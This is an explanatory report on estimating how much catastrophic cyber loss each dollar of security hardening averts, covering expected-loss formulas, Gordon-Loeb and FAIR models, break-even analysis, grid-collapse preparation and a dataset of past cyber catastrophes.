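# Estimating how much catastrophic cyber risk each dollar of hardening removes

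## The quantity to be estimated: catastrophic loss averted per dollar

Cyber hardening is spending that makes a successful attack less likely or less harmful. This includes spending on recovery, so an electricity company that keeps offline copies of its control software and practices restoring them has hardened its network even if it never stops an intruder. Governments harden their own systems and subsidize hardening elsewhere, companies harden their own networks, and some charitable funders pay for work on widely used open-source software. All of them have more possible projects than they can fund.

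A control is a specific security measure. Examples include patching (installing software updates promptly), multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides the password), and segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest). Patching and authentication mostly keep attackers out, while segmentation limits what they can do once inside. Here, an attack succeeds when the attackers reach their goal, such as moving money or halting machinery. A breach is any unauthorized entry, and many breaches go no further.

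The expected loss from an event is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Routine loss is the harm from the frequent, smaller incidents that make up most insurance claims and breach reports. Catastrophic loss here means at least $10 billion of harm from one event, whoever suffers it.

Deciding which systems to harden first is pressing in late 2026 because attackers now use AI agents widely, and governments are responding with money and programs. On 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US government's civilian cyber-defense agency, CISA, reported "numerous incidents" involving software that lets a language model carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical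 infrastructure. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, and most had seen steep rises in breaches in October, many of them between 30 and 100 percent (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). Several of these firms sell help to victims, and the survey counted cases rather than dollars, so it is better evidence of more frequent attacks than of more frequent very large losses. The US Energy Department has begun Project Armor, a five-year effort to harden energy sites (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*, 2026). On 2 December, three US agencies issued a joint statement calling for faster upgrades, with the aim of hardening digital systems before the newest AI capabilities come into wide use (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026).

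### The formula

In one scenario, attackers disable a company whose software processes payments for much of a country. The expected yearly loss from this scenario is the product of three numbers.

*expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does*

Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year, each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and success would cost the country $50 billion. The first two numbers multiply to a yearly chance of 0.10%, and the expected loss is $50 million a year. (Multiplying attempts by chance of success gives the expected number of successes. That is close to the yearly chance of at least one as long as both are small.)

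A control changes one or more of the three numbers. To value it, an analyst calculates the product for every scenario with and without the control, keeps only the events that reach the catastrophic threshold, and divides the difference by the control's cost.

*risk reduction per dollar = (expected catastrophic loss without the measure − expected catastrophic loss with it) ÷ cost of the measure*

Because the losses are yearly, the cost has to be yearly as well. A $10 million upgrade that lasts five years costs about $2 million a year, ignoring interest. But crediting it with five years of protection requires predicting how attackers will change over that time, which is much harder than describing them today.

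Harm also varies within a scenario. One payments outage might last a day and cost $3 billion, while another might last a month. The analyst therefore also needs the share of successful attacks that pass the threshold and the average harm of those that do.

Finally, the ratio for a whole program can mislead someone deciding whether to extend it. Suppose the first $10 million spent on the payments company averts $10 million of expected loss, and a second $10 million, spent on less obvious weaknesses, averts $2.5 million. The average over both is about 63 cents per dollar, but the marginal dollar, meaning the next one spent, averts only 25 cents. A funder choosing where to add money should compare marginal dollars.

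### Two options compared

Option A is a package of controls for a group of mid-sized firms. Each year it costs $10 million and prevents ten incidents that would have cost $2 million each, so it averts $20 million of loss.

Option B also costs $10 million a year. It hardens the payments company, lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000. The yearly chance of the $50 billion event falls from 0.10% to 0.08%, which cuts expected annual loss by $10 million, from $50 million to $40 million.

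Counting all losses, A averts twice as much per dollar as B. But A averts no catastrophic losses, because none of the incidents it prevents comes close to $10 billion, while B averts one dollar of catastrophic loss per dollar spent.

Other common measures would rank these options differently again. The one companies know best is return on security investment, which is the loss averted minus the cost, divided by the cost. If everyone's losses count, A returns 100% and B returns 0%. But a company normally counts only its own losses. Suppose the payments company would bear $2 billion of the $50 billion, and its customers and the rest of the economy would bear the remainder. Then B saves the company an expected $400,000 a year for $10 million, a return of minus 96%.

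That result is the main reason to count catastrophic loss separately. A funder who cared only about total dollars and had only these two options should buy A. But the firms A protects have reason to buy it themselves, because they save more than they spend, while no private buyer would come out ahead on B. The argument is weaker wherever firms fail to buy protection that would pay for itself. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* refers to "long-perceived market inefficiencies" that lead firms to spend too little on security or to spend it badly. In those cases, public money for A may be well spent, and an analyst should report both columns.

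The number of flaws fixed tracks catastrophic loss averted per dollar even less closely. Fixing one flaw in a system that attackers could use to cause a $10 billion event can avert more catastrophic loss than fixing a thousand flaws in systems they couldn't use that way. The Atlantic Council report argues that harm should be the main outcome measured, ahead of internal counts such as the number of vulnerabilities discovered. It also criticizes the implementation plan for the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which assessed only whether agencies had enacted each policy and whether it had a budget, criteria an agency could meet without preventing any loss.

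The chance of any breach is a better measure because it combines the first two terms of the formula, but it leaves out harm. A looks far better by that measure because it prevents ten incidents a year, while B prevents an average of one every 5,000 years.

### Where to draw the line

The $10 billion threshold is a choice, and an analyst could equally well use $100 billion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks and found that their cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model would have to be able to do, often with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". One developer, xAI, instead defines a catastrophic malicious use by its harm, as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

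The choice of what to count can decide the ranking. A further option, Option C, protects a large cryptocurrency exchange. It costs $10 million a year, like the others, and cuts the yearly chance of a $6 billion theft from 1.0% to 0.8%, so it averts an expected $12 million a year. The table gives the expected loss averted each year, in millions of dollars, under four rules for what to count.

| Option | All losses | Events of $1 billion or more | Events of $10 billion or more | Events of $100 billion or more |
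|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: controls for mid-sized firms | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: payments company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C: cryptocurrency exchange | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rules has a different winner, and under the last one nothing on the list is worth buying.

Option C is close to a real case. On 30 October 2026 thieves emptied online wallets belonging to Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) gives two estimates of the haul, $5.9 billion from the analytics firm Chainalysis and $6.3 billion from Binance, which also said that it and its partners had frozen roughly $3 billion. By any of these figures, the theft was between $1 billion and $10 billion. Binance pledged to cover the losses from its insurance fund and its own money. This is some reason to set the line higher, because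 one large company can at least claim to be able to absorb a loss below $10 billion.

Even here, the classification depends on what counts as harm. Prices fell after the theft, with Bitcoin dropping below $77,000. With about 20 million bitcoins in existence, a 1% fall at that price takes about $15 billion off their holders' paper wealth. An analyst who counted that as harm would call the theft catastrophic. It seems better to leave such falls out, since prices can recover within days and the holders have lost no coins, but the analyst has to state the rule before comparing options.

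Deaths raise a similar problem, because a threshold in dollars alone would miss an attack on hospitals or water treatment that killed hundreds of people at modest financial cost. If xAI means its two limits to be equivalent, they imply a value of about $10 million per death, which makes the $10 billion line equivalent to 1,000 deaths. People who reject the conversion can use two thresholds side by side, as xAI does, but they will no longer have a single ranking.

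A sharp threshold also gives odd results for events near it. Suppose faster recovery would turn a $12 billion outage with a 1% annual chance into a $9 billion one. This averts $30 million of expected harm a year, but under a strict reading of the definition it averts $120 million, because the remaining $9 billion loss falls below the threshold and is no longer counted. The simplest fix is to count only the harm actually removed, then vary the threshold to see whether the ranking changes.

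### Four obstacles to an estimate

The inputs so far have been invented, and real ones are hard to get. A yearly chance of 0.10% means one event in a thousand years on average, so no record of past attacks could distinguish it from 0.08%. Records of smaller incidents are also poor, because victims underreport, some intrusions go unnoticed, and indirect costs are hard to trace. The Atlantic Council report recounts that when US government auditors criticized the national strategy for lacking measures of outcomes, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". This leaves B's benefit very uncertain. If B still removes a fifth of the risk, it averts $100 million a year when the true starting chance is 1% and $1 million when it is 0.01%. Counting all losses, B beats A only if the starting chance is above 0.2%,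 and quite possibly nobody can say whether it is.

AI changes the inputs to this estimate. Analysts distinguish the baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no AI or none beyond a stated level, from uplift, which is the increase that AI adds. CISA says that the new frameworks leave attackers' techniques unchanged but add speed and scale, which in the formula means more attempts. If attempts on every target double and nothing else changes, the values of A and B both double and their ranking stays the same. Uneven uplift would change the ranking, for instance if AI helped criminals against mid-sized firms much more than it helped anyone against a well-defended payments company. Tests of a model's capabilities are not enough to determine how uplift differs across targets because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the same capability may pose a manageable risk in one setting and an intolerable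 one in another, depending on the defenses in place and who is attacking.

Attackers also respond to hardening, so the number of attempts on one system depends on how well it and other systems are defended. Displacement occurs when attackers move to another target or method because the first has become harder. Suppose that half of the attacks that B stops would then succeed against a second payments company whose failure would do equal damage. B would avert $5 million, but the first company's records would still show the full improvement. AI may be changing attackers' behavior too. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced little more than automated scanning. In his view, AI agents make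 it easy to give many targets close attention, so being obscure no longer protects anyone. This is one practitioner's reasoning, not a measurement, but if he is right, attack frequencies from earlier years are too low for organizations that attackers used to ignore.

Systems depend on one another, which affects both the chance of a catastrophe and its size. A recent nationwide halt to US flights involved no attacker; MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transportation secretary blamed an improperly configured router. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a newer mutual dependence, in which electricity grids and communications networks increasingly rely on AI while AI relies on electricity, water and communications. They also argue that remedies will become far more expensive once operators have built AI into these systems,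 so delaying hardening may raise its cost.

A shared dependency can greatly increase the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a payments system and its backup each have a 3% yearly chance of failing to an attack, and that catastrophe requires both to fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.09%. Now suppose that both run on one cloud supplier, and that an attack on the supplier has a 0.5% yearly chance of taking down both. The chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.59%, more than six times as high. Most of that risk now comes from the supplier, but an analyst who studied the two systems separately would recommend spending the money on one of them.

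## Cost-effectiveness models of security spending

Companies valued security measures by expected loss long before anyone applied the method to catastrophes. Their models suit frequent, moderate losses, and each fails in a different way when the loss is rare and enormous.

### Annualized loss expectancy and FAIR

The simplest model is annualized loss expectancy, which is the value of an asset multiplied by the share of it that one incident would destroy and by the number of such incidents expected per year. A hospital might value its records system at $20 million and expect ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) to destroy 30% of that value once every five years. Each incident then costs $6 million, and the annualized loss is $1.2 million. If offline backups costing $300,000 a year cut the share destroyed to 10%, the annualized loss falls to $400,000, and the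 backups avert $2.67 of expected loss for each dollar spent.

This method can understate catastrophic losses because it caps the loss at the value of the asset. The payments software in the earlier example might be worth $50 million to its owner, while its failure would cost the country $50 billion. Annualizing also hides the size of individual events. A loss of $1 million every year and a loss of $10 billion once in 10,000 years both average $1 million a year, although only the second is catastrophic.

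Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an open standard for companies, splits the calculation into parts that an analyst can estimate separately. The number of attempts per year is the number of times attackers come into contact with the system multiplied by the chance that they then act. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on how the attackers' skill and resources compare with the strength of the controls. The loss includes primary losses, such as repairs and lost sales, and secondary losses from other people's reactions, such as fines, lawsuits and departing customers.

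The analyst enters a range for each input instead of a single figure. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts usually show the resulting spread of possible losses as a curve giving the chance that a year's losses will exceed each amount.

Estimating expected loss from ranges instead of middle guesses can change the result considerably. In one hypothetical case, an organization faces 2 to 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% to 1% chance of success, and a successful attack causes a loss of $5 million to $500 million. If each range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), multiplying the three medians gives an expected loss of $1.0 million a year. The average over random draws from these distributions is about $4.3 million, more than four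 times as high, because some draws combine high values for all three inputs.

FAIR organizes an analyst's own estimates, and for an event that has never happened, the estimated ranges may be little more than guesses. It also normally counts only one organization's losses, so it includes harm to outsiders only if that harm leads to a fine or lawsuit against the organization. A government could use the same method to estimate losses for the whole country.

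### The Gordon-Loeb model

Neither method determines how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the best-known answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Security managers often shorten it to a rule that a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security.

The model has four quantities. Vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The potential loss, *L*, is the harm from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs, so *vL* is the expected loss without further spending. The extra spending is *z*. The breach function, *S(z, v)*, gives the probability of success that remains after the firm has spent *z*. (Gordon and Loeb assume that every breach causes the full loss, so a breach in their model is a successful attack in the sense used here.)

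The Gordon-Loeb model places three conditions on the breach function, which gives the probability of a breach after a firm spends *z* on security. An invulnerable system stays invulnerable, and a firm that spends nothing keeps its original vulnerability. For a vulnerable system, each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, and the probability approaches zero without reaching it. The firm then chooses *z* to maximize its net benefit.

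*net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z*

The best choice is the point at which the last dollar spent averts exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One simple breach function is *S = v/(az + 1)*, where *S* is the chance of a breach after spending *z* dollars, *v* is the chance with no spending, and *a* measures how productive spending is. With *a* = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. If *v* is 0.6 and a breach would cause a loss *L* of $10 million, the expected loss with no spending is $6 million. At a spending level of *z*, the next dollar averts *avL/(az + 1)²* dollars of expected loss. The first dollar averts $60, while a dollar spent after the first $300,000 averts $3.75. Spending is optimal at the level where the next dollar averts exactly $1.

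*z = (√(avL) − 1)/a = (√60 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $675,000*

The chance of a breach falls from 60% to 7.7%, leaving an expected loss of about $775,000. Spending more would reduce that loss further, but each extra dollar would save less than a dollar, so the firm stops spending at about 11% of its original expected loss.

With this function, the optimal share of expected loss to spend is (√x − 1)/x, where *x* is *avL*, and it peaks at 25% when *x* is 4. The 37% figure applies to two wider classes of function: the fraction form, *v/(az + 1)^β* with β of at least 1, and the exponent form, *v^(az + 1)*. In the exponent form, the optimal share is ln(y)/y, where *y* is *avL* × ln(1/v), and it peaks at 1/e, or about 36.8%. The peak share in the fraction form approaches the same limit as β grows.

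The difference between the two forms matters more than the cap for choosing which systems to harden. The table varies only the vulnerability, with the same *L* and *a* as before and β equal to 1.

| Vulnerability (*v*) | Optimal spending, fraction form | Optimal spending, exponent form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $675,000 | $670,000 |
| 0.90 | $849,000 | $2.13 million |
| 0.97 | $885,000 | $3.56 million |
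| 0.99 | $895,000 | 0 |

At a vulnerability of 0.60, optimal spending is almost the same under the two forms. At 0.97, it is four times as high under the exponent form as under the other and close to the 37% limit. At 0.99, it is zero under the exponent form, because even the first dollar averts slightly less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable systems, since very exposed ones can cost too much to protect, but this holds only if real systems follow the exponent form.

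The 37% cap also depends on the choice of function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed functions that meet all of the original conditions but have optimal spending of up to 50% of expected loss. When he loosened one technical condition, on how smoothly the curve bends, optimal spending could come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if a $5.9 million project would remove nearly all of a $6 million expected loss, and half the project would remove only about half, the firm should buy the whole project. Willemson adds that there is no reason to suppose that either of the original forms describes a real system.

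### Why the 37% rule does not transfer to catastrophes

Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that counts only its own losses. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that harm to others may lead even rational private firms to underinvest in security. In the worked example, if harm to others brings the total loss to ten times the firm's own, so that *L* is $100 million, optimal spending rises to about $2.35 million. At $675,000, where the firm stops, the next dollar would avert $10 of loss, $1 of it the firm's and $9 other people's.

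So ten times the harm justifies only about three and a half times the spending. In the exponent form it justifies even less, about $1.12 million. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) gives a general limit, under which counting harm to others raises optimal spending by no more than 37% of that expected harm. Here the expected harm to others is $54 million, so the limit is about $20 million, far above the actual increase of $1.7 million. This limit has the same weaknesses as the original one, and it would be a mistake to use either as a budget.

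Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss stays below some very large amount, and they state that their model does not cover national assets or cases where the loss could be catastrophic. One reason is that they assume the firm is risk-neutral. It cares only about expected loss, so it is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. A firm should not be indifferent if the larger loss would bankrupt it. The objection to risk neutrality is weaker for a government, since a $10 billion loss is a small part of a large country's yearly output, but it becomes serious again for losses big enough to damage the whole economy.

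Other assumptions of the Gordon-Loeb model fail for governments as well as firms. The model treats the probability of an attack as fixed, regardless of what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds. In that model, the defender's best level of spending is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure and can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes. Gordon and Loeb also leave out investments that protect several systems with correlated risks, which is the usual situation when systems share software suppliers.

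In Gordon and Loeb's model, the probability of a breach starts falling with the first dollar spent, whereas dividing a power plant's network into separate zones might cost $20 million before it stops a single attack. They acknowledge that fixed costs like this raise the share of expected loss that a firm should spend, and that if the costs are large enough, the firm should spend nothing. Leaving out fixed costs can therefore make their 37% figure too low for one project and far too high for another.

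The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2024) presents the model as a framework for decisions and concedes that there is "no silver bullet" for deriving the right amount to spend. It recommends that the marginal cost of reducing risk not exceed the marginal benefit. This rule for when to stop spending still holds for catastrophes, as long as the benefit includes the losses avoided by everyone.

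### When AI raises both the value at stake and the loss

Gordon and Loeb take a system's vulnerability and the possible loss as given, but firms that install AI change both. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI, *A*, and how much to spend on securing it, *d*. The model also includes the AI's capability, *C*, the organization's readiness to use it well, *R*, and the severity of a breach, *H*, which depends on controls that take years to build, such as segmentation and limits on access.

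*profit = (C + R)A − A²/2 − [A/(A + d)] × (H × A × C) − d*

The first two terms are the value of the AI minus the growing cost of fitting it into the organization. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a compromise, and the term after it is the damage. Capability appears twice because better AI does more useful work but also more harm when an attacker takes control of it. Choi limits this second effect to firms whose controls lag behind their AI, where more capable systems receive wider access to data and more authority to act. A firm that gives each system only the access its task requires can weaken or break the link between capability and harm.

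If *H × C* is greater than 1, the firm's best spending on security is *A(√(HC) − 1)*. Otherwise it spends nothing extra. For a fixed amount of AI, Choi's chance of compromise follows the same curve as *v/(az + 1)* in the worked example, with *v* = 1 and *a* = 1/*A*. The 25% cap therefore applies here too, but in Choi's model the firm can also protect itself by using less AI.

In the numerical illustration, Choi bases the severity of a breach in each industry on that industry's average breach cost. As AI capability rises from 0.5 to 2 on the model's scale, a healthcare firm's best level of AI use falls from 1.50 to 1.00, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. A retailer, whose breaches cost less, uses more AI at every step.

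If a financial firm's breaches hurt others as much as the firm itself, the best security spending per unit of AI rises from 0.58 to 1.24, and the best level of AI use falls from 1.84 to 0.53. If a regulator can restrict AI use but cannot make the firm spend more on security, the best level of use falls further, to 0.26.

Choi says these figures are illustrations, not estimates of what any industry does. Capability in the model refers to the firm's own AI, so the results don't show how much AI helps attackers. They do suggest that spending on containment is worth more where operators are installing capable AI. In the illustration, lowering breach severity from the healthcare level to the financial level more than triples the firm's profit from AI at a capability of 2, because breaches do less damage and the firm can use more AI. Choi notes that no dataset records how much authority firms give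 to AI systems of different capability, so whether real organizations behave this way is untested.

### What counts as cost

So far, we have treated cost as a single sum. In practice, a control usually has several costs, and leaving some out can make a poor control look cost-effective.

Capital is the money spent at the start on equipment, software and installation, and its yearly cost should include interest. At 7% interest, a $10 million replacement of an electricity company's control hardware that lasts five years costs about $2.4 million a year, compared with $2 million without interest.

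Upkeep covers licenses, repairs, testing and the staff who run the system. Downtime is the output lost while the company installs or maintains the control. If the hardware's capital cost is about $2.4 million a year, upkeep is $1 million a year, and the company halts operations for two days a year at $300,000 a day, the total is about $4.0 million a year. If the hardware averts $5 million of loss a year, it returns $2.05 per dollar of capital cost, or $1.24 per dollar when upkeep and downtime are included.

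Some controls also make a system less useful all year round. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but unusable. Lost usefulness is harder to put in dollars than a license fee, but it can be the largest cost. In Choi's illustration, cyber risk cuts the healthcare firm's optimal level of AI use from 4.0 to 1.0, and most of the firm's loss is the work the AI would have done.

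A funder also has to decide whose money to count. If a $2 million grant leads an operator to add $2 million of its own, the project averts twice as much risk per grant dollar as per dollar of total cost. If the operator would have paid for the whole project anyway, the grant has averted no risk. Either ratio can be useful, but a funder who uses different ratios for different projects may fund the less cost-effective one.

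The average dollar can also avert much more loss than the marginal dollar. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the firm spends $675,000 to avert about $5.2 million of expected loss, an average of $7.75 per dollar, but the next dollar would avert less than $1.

### Break-even analysis

All the models above need the probability of a loss with and without the control, but break-even analysis needs only the control's cost and the harm a disaster would cause. It gives the break-even probability, which is the smallest reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster that would repay the control's cost.

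*break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ harm from one event*

A program that costs $100 million a year and is aimed at preventing an event that would cause $100 billion of harm must lower the event's yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points to break even. The required reduction is 1 percentage point if the event would cause $10 billion of harm, and 0.01 percentage points if it would cause $1 trillion.

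The break-even risk reduction is most useful alongside a rough range for the starting probability. If the yearly chance of the $100 billion event is 1%, the program has to remove a tenth of the risk to pay for itself, which seems achievable for a serious effort. At 0.2% it has to remove half, and at 0.05% it can't pay for itself even if it removes all the risk. People who disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 2% can still agree that the program is worth buying if they think it would remove at least a fifth of the risk.

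US agencies use break-even analysis for regulations whose costs they can estimate but whose benefits they can't. If a rule would also prevent routine losses, the agency can first subtract those savings from the rule's cost. If the $100 million program saved companies $60 million a year in ordinary incidents, the reduction in catastrophic risk would have to justify only the remaining $40 million, and the break-even reduction in probability would fall to 0.04 percentage point.

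Break-even analysis does not estimate whether a measure will achieve the required risk reduction. Two programs that cost the same and target the same disaster have the same break-even probability, even if only one of them works. The result also depends on which disaster the analyst picks, so an agency that wants its rule to pass can choose a worse one. A tenfold increase in the assumed harm cuts the required reduction to a tenth. The first thing to check in such an analysis is whether the rule could plausibly affect the scenario cited.

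### Preparing for a long loss of electricity

The most extreme scenario for which researchers have attempted a full cost-effectiveness estimate is the loss of electricity and industry across a large part of the world. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) covers several possible causes, including extreme solar storms, the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear detonation, pandemics and coordinated cyberattacks on electricity grids.

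Protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost an estimated $20 billion or so, and protecting grids worldwide would cost about $100 billion. Protection against cyberattack would cost extra. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, the US figure is about $1.9 billion a year. If a national blackout would cost $1 trillion, the investment would break even by cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.19 percentage points.

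The paper evaluates a much cheaper measure, preparing to feed people and keep governments working after the power has failed. This counts as hardening in the broad sense used here because it reduces the harm. The plan includes a $5 million backup radio network with 4,000 receivers and ten large stations that can transmit across oceans. With these receivers, 80% of the world's population could reach printed instructions within a day without motor vehicles. The rest of the money would go to government response plans and to writing and testing instructions, for example on farming with animals and treating water.

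The paper measures benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, on the theory that civilization might not recover from a collapse. Because this unit is hard to interpret, the paper also compares the plan with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any human task. It uses two Monte Carlo models. Model 1 relies largely on Denkenberger's inputs and a poll, and Model 2 uses the inputs of his coauthor Anders Sandberg. The table shows the average inputs for a near-total loss of industry.

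| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a near-total loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of long-term potential lost, with current preparation | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by the preparation | 40% | 3% |
| Cost of the preparation | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years for which it stays effective | 25 | 20 |

The models also include a smaller disaster that disables about a tenth of global industry. Its average yearly chance is 3% in Model 1 and 0.4% in Model 2.

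Multiplying the averages in the table is cruder than the original simulation, but it shows where the models differ. For the near-total case, Model 1 gives about 200 times as much benefit per dollar as Model 2. The largest source of this gap is the effect of the preparation, which differs between the models by a factor of 13. The yearly chance of the disaster contributes another factor of about three.

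To get from average to marginal returns, the authors assume that each dollar's benefit is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They put direct spending so far at under $100,000, so a dollar spent now does about 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth dollar. Tens of millions of dollars spent on related work, such as organic farming, might also count toward the total, which would make the benefit fall less steeply. In Model 1, the authors are more than 99% confident that the next dollar does more good on this preparation than on AGI safety research, and about 88% confident for the 30 millionth dollar, when the plan would be fully funded. In Model 2, which uses Sandberg's inputs, the figures are about 99% and 50%.

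The poll is the weakest part of Model 1. At a 2018 conference of effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers), the audience heard a presentation and then estimated how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's potential, first with current preparation and then after about $30 million of extra spending. Respondents chose among four brackets, and in three of them the highest value was ten times the lowest. Model 1 uses a value near the middle of each bracket on a logarithmic scale. Half of the respondents chose the top bracket, from 10% to 100%, which became 30%. The 40% benefit in the table comes from comparing the two sets of answers, so it depends on these wide brackets and on a self-selected audience's opinion of a plan that nobody had tested at scale.

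The authors also have a stake in the answer. Denkenberger and one of his coauthors work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes this kind of preparation. They disclose the connection and note that two of the four authors have also published on AGI safety. They say that uncertainty about the models would probably lower their confidence figures, but that the conclusion held when they set the four to seven most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. This is a meaningful test, though the authors chose those ranges themselves.

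For someone choosing cyber defenses, the more serious problem is that the estimate cannot be divided by cause. The researchers knew of no quantitative estimate of the probability of a coordinated cyberattack on this scale, so the 3% and 0.3% figures combine it with solar storms, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The value of securing grid control systems depends on how much of the risk comes from cyberattacks, whereas a plan for surviving without electricity helps whatever the cause. The comparison with AGI research also dates from 2021, and both the risk from AI and the money spent on reducing it have changed a great deal since.

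A reader who gives no weight to the distant future can still run a break-even test. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and a near-total loss of industry would surely destroy at least one year's worth. With Model 2's yearly chance of 0.09%, the expected loss is $90 billion a year. The preparation costs about $2.5 million a year, so it would have to avert only about 0.003% of that loss to break even. It passes easily, but so would almost any cheap plan against a harm this large, including one that didn't work. The remaining question is whether the radios and instructions would work in a real collapse, and a trial in one region would help answer it more than a better model would.

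*Quantitative risk analysis of cyber attacks on Cyber Physical Power System substations* (Abel, 2023), a master's thesis, maps the routes attackers could take through a digital electricity substation and simulates how long each would take. The measures tested, which include segmentation, intrusion detection and a honeypot (a decoy system that lures attackers and reveals their presence), cut the modeled risk by between 21.8% and 93%. The honeypot costs $28,000. All the measures together cost $413,000 and avert an estimated loss of up to $15.9 billion.

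These returns are too high to take at face value. The reductions imply a starting risk of about $17 billion for the attack scenarios studied, at a substation with no protection. Few operators start from there, and almost any measure that works will show a high return against that baseline. The ranking is more informative than the amounts. Remote attestation, which checks whether a device is running unaltered software, had no significant effect on the risk because the simulated attackers took a different route through the substation. Abel still reports a return of −2,066 for it, whereas a measure that did nothing would lose only its own cost, a return of −1. The most likely explanation is a small random difference between two simulations, which is magnified because the risk is in the billions of dollars and the cost is in the thousands.

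## What past losses say about rare, very large ones

Every model in the previous section takes the starting probability of the disaster as an input, and the record of past losses is the natural source for it. The record is short, and much of it rests on press estimates, but it gives a rough range for the probability of events of about $10 billion. It does little to narrow the range for events ten times larger.

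### Twenty-four events since 1998

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) presents what he calls the first dataset of economic losses from past cyber catastrophes. He started with sixteen events from earlier work, searched the web for more, and kept the twenty-four that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. A $1 billion threshold would have excluded two of them. He left out large losses to a single victim, so the Binance theft would not count. He included the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, although a faulty software update caused it, not an attack.

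The table lists the ten largest. The last column gives the range of published estimates in the dollars of the time.

| Event | Year | Loss, billions of 2025 dollars | Published estimates, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | 73.0 | 30–37.1 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 72.8 | 4–38.5 |
| Klez | 2001 | 39.6 | 9–19.8 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 32.3 | 7.7–15 |
| Yaha | 2003 | 21.7 | 11.1 |
| Swen | 2003 | 18.1 | 9.15–10.4 |
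| Minmail | 2003 | 17.5 | 8.85 |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Conficker | 2008 | 15.9 | 9–9.1 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 13.0 | 3–57 |

Most of these ten were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. NotPetya, which destroyed data in at least 65 countries, is the smallest and the only one after 2008. The next largest events on the list, WannaCry and Zeus, cost $5.2 billion each, well short of $10 billion.

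The underlying estimates are weak. Johansmeyer found 93 in 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst viruses of all time, which tend to copy one another. For SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, he chose figures that match those of mi2g, a security firm that gave no method for them and that other experts accused of exaggerating cyber risk. He treats the accusations as a sign of mi2g's credibility, which is a strange inference. For NotPetya, he used the White House figure of $10 billion and set aside RAND's range of $3 billion to $57 billion. The $8 billion estimate he cites alongside it comes from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. He is open about all of this and invites other researchers to replace his numbers.

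Taken at face value, the list has ten events of $10 billion or more in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, or 0.36 a year (one every 2.8 years). It has only one in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or about 6% a year. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15% to 33% a year. Starting the count just after Conficker also makes the recent rate look lower than a start date chosen in advance would.

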